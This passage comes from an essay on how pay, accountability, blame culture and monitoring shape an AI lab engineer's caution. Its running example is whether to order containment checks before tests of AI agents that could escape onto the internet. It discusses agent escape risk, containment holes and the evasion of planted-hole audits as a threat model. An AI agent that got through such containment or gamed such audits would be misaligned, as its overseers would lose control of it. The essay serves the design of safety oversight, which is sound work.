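| Hers, if b = 0.01 and s = 0.1 | $50 | $2,000 | $200 | Both |

If she bears a thousandth of the harm and a fifth of the cost, she behaves as though the check cost $1 million, and would ask for one only if the chance of an escape were above 1 in 20. Raising her share of the harm to a tenth leads her to the right choice on both tests, because neither is close to the borderline. But her shares of the harm and the cost still differ, so she would wrongly skip the check on a test with a 1 in 3,000 chance of an escape.

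If delay then stops costing the engineer much, she checks the mild test too. This is over-caution, since she spends $5,000, nearly all of it other people's money, to prevent $2,000 of damage. A manager who keeps raising the penalty for harm can therefore raise it too far, and can't tell when to stop without knowing what delay costs the engineer.

The company could instead penalise the engineer for skipping a check, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose she has the shares in the second row. A penalty worth less than $980 to her changes nothing, and one worth more than $998 makes her check both tests. She checks only the risky test if the penalty falls in the narrow gap between those figures. A flat penalty thus works much like a rule. To get selective caution, the manager has to judge whether skipping the check was reasonable for that test, which requires understanding the test.

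### More caution or better judgement

The formula assumes that the engineer knows p. In practice she has to guess it from some clues, and accountability may change how readily she worries without improving her guesses.

Tetlock and Mellers analyse accountability using signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to raise an alarm. Their example is an analyst who must decide which countries are trying to build nuclear weapons. She will make mistakes however much pressure she is under, because some innocent countries look guilty and some guilty ones look innocent. If she fears missing a weapons programme, she will accuse more innocent countries, and if she fears raising a false alarm, she will miss more programmes. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it improves the information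 analysts work with or how they process it.

The engineers in the invented company sent in 40 of their 200 monthly tests, made up of nine of the ten leaks and 31 harmless tests. Suppose heavier penalties make them nervous enough to send in 99% of leaks instead of 90%. If their suspicions follow the bell curves that simple versions of the theory assume, they will also send in about 100 harmless tests a month. Their judgement is no better than before, and catching about one more leak a month on average requires about 69 more unnecessary checks.

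Even so, moving the threshold may be worthwhile if a single leak could be ruinous. Tetlock and Mellers accept that matching people's thresholds to what the organisation wants has value. But they warn that staff who think the new threshold serves political fashion may stop thinking carefully, because conforming is an easier way to get ahead.

### When having to explain improves thinking

Psychologists have done many experiments on whether people think better when they expect to justify themselves. The standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), examines when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse.

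Tetlock told a journalist (Beck, 2017) that accountability helps when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They then have a reason to look for objections the audience might raise. Most forms of accountability don't meet these conditions. People who know what the audience wants tend to give it that, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

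So it matters when the engineer has to explain herself and to whom. If she must present her test plan to a respected reviewer whose opinion she can't predict, she will probably look for weaknesses in the containment beforehand. If she answers to a manager who plainly wants the test finished, she will more likely prepare an argument for starting. And if nobody asks her to explain the plan until the agent has escaped, she will defend what she did.

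According to Tetlock and Mellers, accountability made people in some experiments better at estimating probabilities and more attentive to evidence against their own view. In others it made them more defensive, more easily distracted by weak clues, and more likely to put more effort into a failing plan because they had already invested in it.

Personal accountability has also made people avoid risks and unknown odds rather indiscriminately, which is the kind of over-caution in the table's last row. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) report in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* that accountable people favour existing arrangements more strongly if a change would hurt someone. An engineer might therefore keep a containment tool that leaks often, because she would be blamed for the rarer faults of a better one.

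Working professionals may respond differently from experimental volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertisements with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. It also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not these were accurate. That combination would be bad in an AI company, because a confident engineer is less likely to ask someone to check their work.

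Stephenson and Gersen (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, show that a badly informed overseer will sometimes reward bad actions instead of good ones, even if everybody is rational, so that more accountability makes conduct worse. They write mainly about voters and presidents, but the same could happen with an executive who can't assess containment and takes an engineer's frequent requests for checks as a sign of incompetence. The more power he has over her career, the more reason she has to keep her doubts to herself.

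### Judging the method or the result

Many psychologists recommend process accountability, which means judging people by how they made a decision rather than by how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review laboratory studies in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and abandon failing projects sooner. One explanation is that people feel safe if they use a defensible method, and so think more clearly. Under outcome accountability, people have to be right but aren't told how, which one pair of researchers compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

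The effect of outcome accountability depends on the task. In one set of experiments, it made people worse at simple analytical problems but better at problems they had to judge as a whole.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to workplaces. The volunteers usually didn't know which methods their judges preferred, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually know what their managers regard as good practice and can imitate it, even when it is inadequate. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Researchers typically interviewed people in the process groups about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while some people in the outcome groups only received a bonus for correct answers. Patil and colleagues think process accountability would do less good if it made people feel that their employer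 considered them incompetent.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), the largest long-term comparison, studied 1,850 people who forecast world events for ten months. The questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. Everyone first received the same 90 minutes of training in methods such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

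The researchers then randomly assigned people to three kinds of accountability. They judged the outcome group on accuracy alone. They judged the process group half on how actively its members worked, such as how often they updated a forecast, and half on how useful other trained forecasters found their written reasoning. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, their 75% and the 25% they gave to its not occurring are each off by 0.25, so they score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast and the confidence in the right answer that would give the same score on a yes-or-no question.

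| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome group did best, and its lead over the process group grew with time. In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored 0.411, equivalent to 55%, against 0.282 for people judged on outcomes, though Chang and colleagues warn that those two groups were not well matched. The process group was better at sharing knowledge, because its explanations improved readers' accuracy more. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer or simpler process score might have worked better.

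The result is encouraging for supporters of personal responsibility, but forecasters learn from their mistakes far faster than the engineer can. People in the outcome group received new scores about three times a month. If the engineer runs 24 risky tests a year without checks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, she will wait about 42 years on average for her first escape, and until then her outcomes will be perfect however careless she is.

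A company could avoid this problem by scoring her on something that happens more often. Before each containment review, she could write down the chance that the reviewer will find a leak, and the company could give her a Brier score every month. The score rewards honest estimates, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating the danger or playing it down. With ten leaks in 200 tests, her team would soon learn whose doubts to trust. The company would have to review a random sample of the tests she considered safe, or it would never discover what she had missed.

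Forecasting is also only one kind of task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgement on tasks that were politically charged or involved a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse. A decision about whether to delay a launch could be both. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), Patil, Tetlock and Mellers describe how people can err in opposite ways when conditions change, by following the rules too closely or by straying too far from them. Process accountability seems more likely to encourage the first error, and outcome accountability the second.

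### Doctors who order too many tests

Medicine has a real example of the over-caution in the formula. A doctor who misses a tumour may face a lawsuit, while a doctor who orders an unnecessary scan usually passes the bill to an insurer. Because his b is close to zero and his s is not, he has reason to order scans that cost far more than they are worth.

When doctors order tests because they fear liability, researchers call it defensive medicine. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that most defensive medicine does patients some good. But its report *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* also describes how fear of liability makes doctors unwilling to tolerate even slight uncertainty, so they order tests with very small expected benefits and high costs.

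David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors by post in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, such as emergency medicine and neurosurgery (summarised in Chan, *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*). Fox News' *Doctors' Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care* reports that 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% ordered tests, procedures or referrals for defensive reasons.

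These figures show how common the habit is but not how much unnecessary care it produces, because a doctor who ordered one needless scan last year could also answer yes. The researchers surveyed doctors in May 2003, after several large insurers had left the state and premiums had risen sharply. Doctors angry about their premiums may have been inclined to blame lawsuits for what they did.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured behaviour instead of asking about it. Active-duty members of the American armed forces can't sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but they can sue over negligent care at a civilian one. Military and civilian hospitals may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at dependants and retirees, who can sue in both places. If care differs more between the two kinds of hospital for active-duty patients than for the others, the right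 to sue probably explains the extra difference. The researchers also studied base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that doctors spent about 5% less on hospital patients who could not sue, and did 22% less diagnostic testing. Two methods gave similar results. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, though they did not consider this conclusive. The evidence comes from the military, where doctors are more likely to be on a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than most people, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

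This is much better evidence than the survey. It suggests that much of the extra testing was over-caution, and that doctors did not become reckless when patients lost the right to sue. Military doctors presumably still cared about their patients and answered to their superiors. Taking away one source of accountability, such as lawsuits, may do little harm if others remain.

The engineer at the AI company usually faces the opposite incentives from the doctor. Her manager notices every delay, while the harm from an escaped agent is rare and falls mostly on strangers, so she is more likely to skip useful checks than to ask for useless ones. That could change abruptly after a disaster if the company starts punishing anyone connected with an escape and stops objecting to delays.

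Fear can also make people avoid risky work. Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* uses the term "avoidance behavior" for doctors' efforts to distance themselves from sources of legal risk. Such efforts can affect the care of a single patient or what a doctor is willing to practise. An engineer who would be blamed for any escape might likewise refuse to test the most dangerous agents, even though those are the ones the company most needs tested.

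### Blame and hidden mistakes

Penalties for harm encourage people to be careful, but they also discourage people from reporting problems they discover afterwards. Suppose the engineer discovers that her agent could have reached the internet through a hole in the shared containment, and nobody else has noticed. If she says nothing, her colleagues will run another 200 tests with the same hole, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape. Together, those tests carry an 18% chance of at least one $20 million loss. Almost none of that loss would fall on her, since the tests are not hers, so even the prospect of a mild reprimand for her own test could keep her silent.

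According to Dobbe, one of Leveson's lessons is that "Blame is the enemy of safety", because it distracts people from how the whole system produced an accident. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, most journalists focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and having no adequate way to stop them from growing complacent.

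Dobbe mentions several reasons people give for not using a reporting system, including unclear forms, a lack of follow-up, and fear that someone will use the information against them or a colleague. A promise not to punish honest mistakes addresses only the fear. If the engineer reports three leaks and hears nothing back, she may not report a fourth.

Just culture also needs someone to decide which mistakes were honest. This is difficult after an accident, because hindsight makes the danger look obvious. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker therefore puts most weight on how an organisation makes the decision. In Dobbe's summary, he recommends three steps:

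- Set up a process for handling accidents and apparently risky acts, separate from performance reviews, with open reasoning and a right of appeal.
- Decide who takes part, and include impartial people from across the organisation as well as people who know the work.
- Decide who chooses the participants, so that managers don't impose the whole arrangement from above.

Dobbe's evidence for just culture is mostly experience from health care and aviation, where programmes to encourage people to share safety information have accompanied better ways of holding individuals responsible. He gives no figures for reports or accidents before and after, and he acknowledges that Boeing made unsafe choices about the 737 MAX in an industry known for its safety culture. Just culture is a plausible way to get people to speak up, but this evidence doesn't show how well it works.

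A company could test whether just culture makes its engineers more willing to report near misses by comparing their reports with its network logs, which record some near misses whether or not anyone mentions them. Counting reports alone would not be enough. If engineers reported three of the ten near misses in the logs before the company introduced just culture, and eight of ten a year later, they had probably become more willing to report them.

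Just culture protects people who make honest mistakes, which lowers s in the formula and could make some of them less careful. The military hospitals give some reason to think that this loss of care may be small where people have other motives to be careful. Just culture also keeps the penalty for recklessness, and in that respect it is a form of process accountability. An engineer who misses a hole that nobody could have seen is not at fault, even if the agent escapes.

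### Harm beyond anyone's means

If the engineer has $200,000 and the agent does $20 million of damage, she can pay for at most 1% of it. A risky test then exposes her to an average loss of $200, still much less than the $1,000 that waiting costs her if b is 0.2. The check would be worth it to her only if she had more than $1 million at stake. In the third row of the table, she behaved well when she bore a tenth of the harm, but that would require her to have $2 million to lose.

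People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it, and a court can't change this by ordering them to pay more. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Companies can be judgment-proof too. A company worth $10 billion loses about the same amount whether its agent does $10 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more on avoiding the larger disaster.

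Prison and disgrace can frighten people who have no money to lose, and Hammurabi's code put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. An engineer may also care far more about injuring strangers than about any fine. But severe punishments give people even stronger reasons to hide what they did, and a company can't control how strong anyone's conscience is.

The company can instead lower b. If the engineer can bear only 1% of the harm, the company can try to arrange her pay and duties so that she also bears only 1% of the cost of waiting. The check then costs her $50 and saves her $200 on the risky test but only $20 on the mild one, so she checks only the risky test, as she should.

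This works less well as the possible harm grows. If the agent could do $20 billion of damage, her $200,000 is one part in 100,000 of it. To keep the same proportion, her share of the cost of a $5,000 check could be no more than five cents. She would then hardly care whether the check was done, and wanting to see the result tonight would be enough to make her skip it.

### Dangers that people don't believe in

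Even if the engineer bore all the cost and all the harm, she would act on her own estimate of the chance of an escape, which may be wrong. Suppose a test carries a 1 in 1,000 risk and she thinks it is 1 in 10,000. She expects the check to save her $2,000, which is less than its full $5,000 cost, so she skips it. Taleb and Sandis would have the mechanic fly in the helicopter he repaired, but if he is sure that his repair is sound, he will get in without checking it again.

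A larger penalty could make up for her mistake, but it would make colleagues with accurate estimates too cautious. If the company made her share of the harm ten times her share of the cost, she would check the risky test despite underestimating its risk. Under the same penalty, those colleagues would ask for a check on every test with more than a 1 in 40,000 chance of an escape, although a check is worth its cost only above 1 in 4,000. The company would have to match each person's penalty to their error, and if it knew the errors, it could tell people about them instead.

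Penalties could add very little deterrence against the worst disasters, because everyone's life is already at stake. An AI researcher whose work killed billions of people would probably die too. But that prospect won't slow her down if she thinks the chance is one in a billion. And if she believes the risk to her own life is real but small, she may accept it for the sake of the work, as mountaineers do, without giving any weight to the billions of others who would share it.

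## How pay, promotion and duties shape a team's caution

The company's pay, promotion decisions and assigned duties largely determine what the engineer loses by waiting for a containment check and what she loses if an agent escapes. The company can change all three. But it often rewards her as part of a team, and a reward that would make one person careful may have very little effect when twenty people share it.

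### Twenty people sharing one bonus

Suppose the engineer's team has 20 members and a bonus pool of $400,000, which it loses if there is an incident during the year. A precaution that cuts the chance of an incident by one percentage point is worth $4,000 to the team on average. The engineer gets only a twentieth of that, or $200. If working late and annoying her managers is as bad for her as losing $1,000, she is better off skipping the precaution.

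Her colleagues face the same choice. Suppose each of the 20 can take one such precaution, and the effects add up. If everyone does, the chance of an incident falls by 20 percentage points, and each person gains $4,000 for $1,000 of trouble. But whatever the others do, each person saves $1,000 and loses only $200 by skipping her own precaution. They may therefore all skip their precautions, although they would all be better off if everyone took them.

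Economists call this free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why a team can't fix it by dividing its earnings differently. The engineer and her colleagues would each weigh the precaution correctly if they each gained the whole $4,000 from it, but their shares of a fixed pool can't add up to more than the pool. If she gets a larger share, somebody else gets a smaller one and has less reason to be careful.

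Holmstrom's solution is for the employer to keep any money the staff lose, rather than share it among the team. In the example, the engineer needs $100,000 at stake for 1% of it to cover her $1,000 of trouble. The company could promise each of the 20 staff a bonus of that size and keep the whole $2 million if there is an incident. Holmstrom suggested that this option gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the staff an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide everything among themselves.

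Few engineers would welcome such a contract, since one who did everything right could lose $100,000 because of a colleague's mistake. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. It also analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one team member when the result is bad. In theory, this contract can produce the ideal amount of effort in more situations than any other contract that balances the budget. In a real team of 20, it would also give 19 people a strong reason to hide a bad result.

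Making the team smaller is less drastic. If five people shared the $400,000, the precaution would be worth $800 to whoever took it. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output. Taleb and Sandis's argument about shame is another reason to prefer small teams. But small teams don't help much with dangers that arise between teams.

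Managers sometimes rank teams against each other instead. In Holmstrom's analysis, competition is useful only as a source of information. For example, if a fault in a shared tool makes every team's containment leak in March, the manager can compare the teams and see that none was especially careless. A prize for the safest team would add little to that comparison, and could stop teams from telling each other about near misses.

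### Paying for launches and hoping for care

A company can measure how many products a team launches much more easily than how carefully it works. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer wants several things from the same person but can measure only some of them. In such jobs, incentive pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

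Suppose the engineer earns a bonus of α₁ for each extra hour she spends on launches and α₂ for each extra hour on care, and minds only the total number of hours she works. If α₁ is larger, she spends every hour on launches. She is willing to do both only if α₁ equals α₂. When the company can't measure care at all, α₂ is zero, so α₁ must also be zero if the company wants her to do both. The best contract can therefore be a fixed salary, even though launches are easy to count and the engineer would respond strongly to a launch bonus. This assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

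If a company can measure care only roughly, a bonus for care partly rewards luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay that depends on a single noisy measure has a cost of ½rα²σ², where r is how much the employee dislikes risk, α is the bonus rate and σ² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the bonus rate quadruples this cost. Whether a team has an incident in a given year is mostly luck, so the company can afford only a weak bonus for avoiding one. It should then keep the launch bonus weak as well, or staff will shift time from care to launches.

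Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers based on their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. Some teachers may also cheat to raise the scores. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave answers to her geography students to improve her own rating.

The theory fits some facts about ordinary businesses. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when part of the job is hard to measure. Franchise owners have strong financial incentives, while managers of identical company-owned shops receive no incentive pay. But these examples concern selling, and we can't tell from the theory how large the effect on safety would be.

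Promotion can have the same effect as a launch bonus. Suppose a promotion is worth $50,000 a year and each extra launch raises an engineer's chance of getting it by four percentage points. Each launch is then worth $2,000 a year to her on average, even if her contract includes no bonus. A company that abolishes launch bonuses but promotes the people with the most launches has changed engineers' incentives very little.

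Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people, with strong incentives for the first group and weak ones for the second. An AI company could give product engineers a bonus for launches and pay containment reviewers a fixed salary. But the engineers would still decide how carefully to build the containment, and the bonus would give them a reason to argue with the reviewers.

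In the model, it is also better to make one person responsible for each task. High-reliability organisations seem to do the opposite when they give people overlapping duties. Both approaches can work together if building the containment and checking it are treated as separate tasks, each with its own owner. Overlapping duties fail when two people each assume that the other has checked.

An employer can also encourage care by limiting what competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints on staff as a substitute for performance pay, and expect companies to rely on them when performance is hard to assess. One such constraint is a ban on starting live tests without a signature. Under that rule, an engineer gains nothing by saving half a day, so the company doesn't have to put a value on her caution.

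### When a safety bonus buys silence

The shared bonus also rewards hiding an incident far more than preventing one. Suppose the engineer discovers in November that one of her agents got into another company's server in June, and nobody else knows. The precaution she could have taken in June was worth $200 to her. Staying silent now is worth her full $20,000 share of the pool, and it saves another $380,000 for her colleagues, who won't thank her for speaking up.

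BP's refinery at Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress. In March 2005 an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which was chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and included Leveson. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and mistakenly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Even an accurate count of falls would have been poor evidence about the risk of explosions. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took a yearly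 drop in lost laptops as evidence that its agents were well contained.

According to GAO, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. It also found that Texas City lacked a trusting, open environment, whereas BP's Cherry Point refinery had a very good one. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. It did not investigate what caused the explosion, so its findings can't show that the bonuses contributed to it.

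There is little direct evidence that such bonuses keep people quiet. GAO found only one study that tested whether rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting. That study, a survey of nurses about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, found no effect. GAO didn't consider this conclusive, because people may not know or remember how often others report. Three other studies found that incentive schemes reduced injuries, but none measured how many injuries went unreported, and recorded injuries would also fall if workers hid more of them.

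GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials, several of whom thought these rewards could discourage workers from reporting injuries. They expected the problem to be worst when the injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is large, or when a whole team loses its reward because of one injury. Researchers can't easily check this because they don't have access to workers' medical records.

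These bonuses may also spread when outsiders ask for proof of safety. GAO surveyed American manufacturers in 2010. Among those that did contract work for other companies, 38% rewarded low injury rates if potential customers had asked for their rates, compared with 13% if customers had not asked. Customers may ask more often about dangerous work, so their requests may not be the cause. But an AI company whose customers or regulators ask how many incidents it has had will be tempted to reward staff for keeping the number low.

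The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, acted on the risk without conclusive evidence. In 2011 it barred employers in one of its voluntary programmes from rewarding low injury rates, and by 2013 it had extended the ban to a second programme, according to GAO.

GAO's review gives more support to a good safety culture than to any kind of bonus. Three of the four studies that examined reporting found people were more likely to report injuries or accidents where the safety culture was good. GAO concluded that how employers manage safety matters more than any single programme.

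### Safety in executives' pay

Free riding is a smaller problem at the top of a company. Suppose a chief executive would lose $1 million after a serious incident, and can cut the chance of one by ten percentage points by delaying a product. The delay is worth $100,000 to her, five hundred times what the engineer's precaution was worth to the engineer. The chief executive also decides what managers ask of everyone else.

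Two large companies have tied pay to safety or security in recent years. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans, and later made security part of every employee's performance review. Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in its bonus plan in 2024, after a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX airliners in flight.

It is hard to know whether such schemes work, because both companies made many other changes at the same time, and those could explain a later fall in security breaches or manufacturing defects. The choice of measure also matters, because executives who earn a bonus for completing a security plan may neglect any danger the plan left out. A bonus for fewer recorded defects, much like a bonus for few injuries, gives a factory a reason to record fewer.

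### Paying people to find hazards

A company can reward staff for reporting problems instead of rewarding silence. OSHA prefers rewards for identifying hazards or taking part in investigations of near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). Examples include T-shirts for members of a safety committee and small rewards for suggesting improvements.

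The evidence for these rewards is mixed. One study that GAO reviewed found that rewarding safe behaviour reduced injuries, while rewarding low injury rates had no effect. Another found that rewarding behaviour did not affect how many injuries and near misses people reported, though it relied on workers' perceptions. GAO considered a third study inconclusive.

Some technology companies may pay for hazard reports only when the predicted failure occurs. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people whose work involved possible harms from AI systems. One described a former employer where staff could submit documents about potential failures. Anyone who had reported a failure that later occurred received a bonus.

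Paying a bonus only if a reported hazard later causes a disaster discourages people from submitting trivial hazards, but it works badly for rare ones. Suppose the bonus is $10,000 and an engineer notices a hole that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an escape. Reporting it is worth $10 to her on average. If the company fixes the hole because of her report, she gets nothing, so she has a small reason to hope that nobody fixes it.

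It would be better to pay as soon as an independent reviewer confirms the hole. If the company in the earlier example paid $500 for each of its ten leaks a month, it would spend $5,000 a month, the price of one containment check. Staff could abuse this too. An engineer could leave a hole for a friend to find and split the reward, or report one hole as five. Keeping the reward small makes these tricks less tempting, and the company could replace part of the money with recognition.

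Rewarding an engineer for finding hazards may not be enough if her employer would rather not know about them. Martelaro and colleagues report that organisations have had reason to avoid looking for hazards, because knowing about one can make them culpable. One consultant they interviewed complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer staff. Only eight of the 37 people they approached took part, and two of those wanted to see the questions first to check they were allowed to answer. That suggests hazards are a sensitive subject, though eight interviews are too few to show how common these practices are.

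### A budget for failure

Google's error budgets tie a team's caution to how well its service is running, because new features are delayed once the service has failed more than its target allows. If the target is 99.9% availability over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes of downtime.

| Target | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
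| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

Suppose the service with the 99.9% target fails for 30 minutes on the tenth day. It has 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime left for the next 20 days, so the team has good reason to postpone a risky release. If the service reaches the 29th day with 40 minutes left, the team can reasonably take the risk. The team can therefore be selectively cautious without its manager judging every release.

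The budget also addresses part of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. It gives developers who want to launch a reason to prevent failures, because too many failures will stop their launches. This works because the company can measure failures to the minute. But the budget does not protect against dangers outside the measure, so a service could leak its users' private messages all month and still be available 100% of the time.

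It also works only if failures are frequent and small. A large internet service has enough minor faults for its engineers to see within weeks whether they are being too careless. Agent escapes are much rarer. Suppose a company decides to tolerate a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape per test but is actually taking ten times that risk. If it runs 2,400 tests a year, it still has a 79% chance of getting through the year without an escape. When one happens, the harm may be far greater than the company meant to allow.

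A containment team could instead base its failure budget on a more frequent kind of failure. The company could secretly plant 20 holes a month in its own containment, count how many the engineers and reviewers miss, and pause live tests after any month in which they miss five or more. If they miss 10% of holes on average, tests would pause after about 4% of months, compared with about 76% if they miss 30%. The company would therefore learn about a decline in a month or two, with no harm to anyone.

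Hiding failures can't save this budget, because the company knows how many holes it planted. But engineers might learn to recognise the planted holes, and managers who want to keep testing might choose easy ones. The person who plants them should therefore report to somebody who doesn't need the tests to continue. And if real leaks look different, a team could do well on the planted holes and still miss the real leaks.

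### Being on call for your own work

Many software companies make the engineers who wrote a program take turns responding to its alarms, including at night. An engineer who knows that a careless change may wake her at three in the morning has a reason to test it properly before she goes home. The arrangement gives her a small personal stake in the result. The harm reaches her within hours, she can usually tell what caused it, and it is mild enough for her to bear.

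On-call duty does less to encourage caution when engineers take turns. In a group of ten, a careless engineer's mistake has a nine in ten chance of waking somebody else. The company can solve this by first calling the engineer who made the change, but it must know whose change caused the fault, which is harder when several people changed the program that day.

The engineer at the AI company could stay on call whenever her own agent is running. She might then start fewer tests at midnight and more in the morning, when colleagues are around to help. But alarms detect only what somebody designed them to detect. An agent that quietly copies a few passwords might not set off an alarm until months later, possibly after the worst damage.

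Night duty also makes people tired, which may make them less careful. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers at 35 hospitals. At the start of a 12-hour shift, staff washed their hands 43% of the times they entered a room, but by the end only 35%. An AI company that puts its engineers on call should therefore let them rest before they approve anything the next day.

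### Watching each person

If a company can't measure the results of care, it can sometimes measure the careful act. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied hospitals that did this with hand-washing. More than 5,200 caregivers in 71 hospital units wore badges that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser. The study followed the units for up to three and a half years.

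Monitoring greatly improved hand-washing. Staff without badges didn't change their behaviour, UCLA Anderson Review reports, which makes it less likely that something else in the hospitals was responsible. Hand-washing kept improving until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above its level before monitoring. The researchers estimated that it would take ten years of such decline to lose the whole gain.

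Some units later stopped monitoring individuals, and hand-washing in those units fell below its level before monitoring began. The researchers suspected that outside pressure had replaced staff's own motivation to wash their hands. That would be worrying for anyone who hopes to start a good habit with monitoring and then stop monitoring. But the units that stopped may also have differed in other ways. For instance, their managers may have lost interest in hygiene generally.

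Monitoring helped most in units where people already washed their hands more often, which suggests that culture and rules can strengthen each other. But this also means it helped least where staff most needed to improve. The researchers advised managers to keep supporting the monitoring system after installing it.

The badges recorded only that someone had used a dispenser, which is easy to do without cleaning one's hands properly. An engineer could similarly request a containment review just to get it logged, and give the reviewer a plan too vague to assess. Monitoring whether she requests reviews works best alongside a measure of whether the reviews find anything, such as the planted holes.

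### A design for the engineer's team

The table shows how the engineer's company could combine these ideas. It would not pay a bonus for a year without incidents, since that would mostly reward staff for not reporting them.

| Element | Evidence for it | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the engineer a fixed salary and don't promote people for launches alone | The theory of Holmstrom and Milgrom, with some support from how firms pay sales staff and shop managers | Managers keep favouring fast colleagues informally |
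| Give containment review to a separate person whose pay doesn't depend on launches | The same theory, plus the loss of independence at NASA and Boeing | The company hires agreeable reviewers, or a reviewer blocks everything to avoid blame |
| Pay a small reward for each hole a reviewer confirms | Mixed results in the studies GAO reviewed, and one employer's scheme described to Martelaro and colleagues | Staff create holes, split one into several reports, or share rewards with friends |
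| Pause live tests when the team misses too many planted holes | Software companies' experience with error budgets, though not with containment | Engineers learn to recognise planted holes, or managers plant easy ones |
| Keep the engineer on call while her agent runs | Common practice in software, but little evidence about rare disasters | She makes the alarms less sensitive |
| Compare test logs with signed checks every month | The hand-washing study by Staats and colleagues, where the gain later shrank | She gets a signature for a plan that nobody could properly assess |

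The first two elements matter most because they remove reasons to hurry that would undermine the others. A $500 reward for finding a hole won't have much effect if the engineer expects to lose a promotion for delaying the launch to fix it. The company also has to keep funding the monthly comparison after the numbers improve, when a manager looking for savings is most likely to cut it.

None of the evidence tests the whole combination. A company with 20 similar teams could introduce the combination in ten chosen at random and secretly plant the same holes in all 20. After a year, it could compare how many holes each group missed and how many days each group spent waiting.

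## When fixed rules do better than judgement

The design for the engineer's team fixes some decisions in advance, such as when live tests must pause, and leaves others to her. A company has to make this choice for hundreds of kinds of decision. It can choose better by asking what makes a particular decision suitable for a rule, since a general preference for culture or for rules doesn't help much.

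### Two ideas of what a rule is

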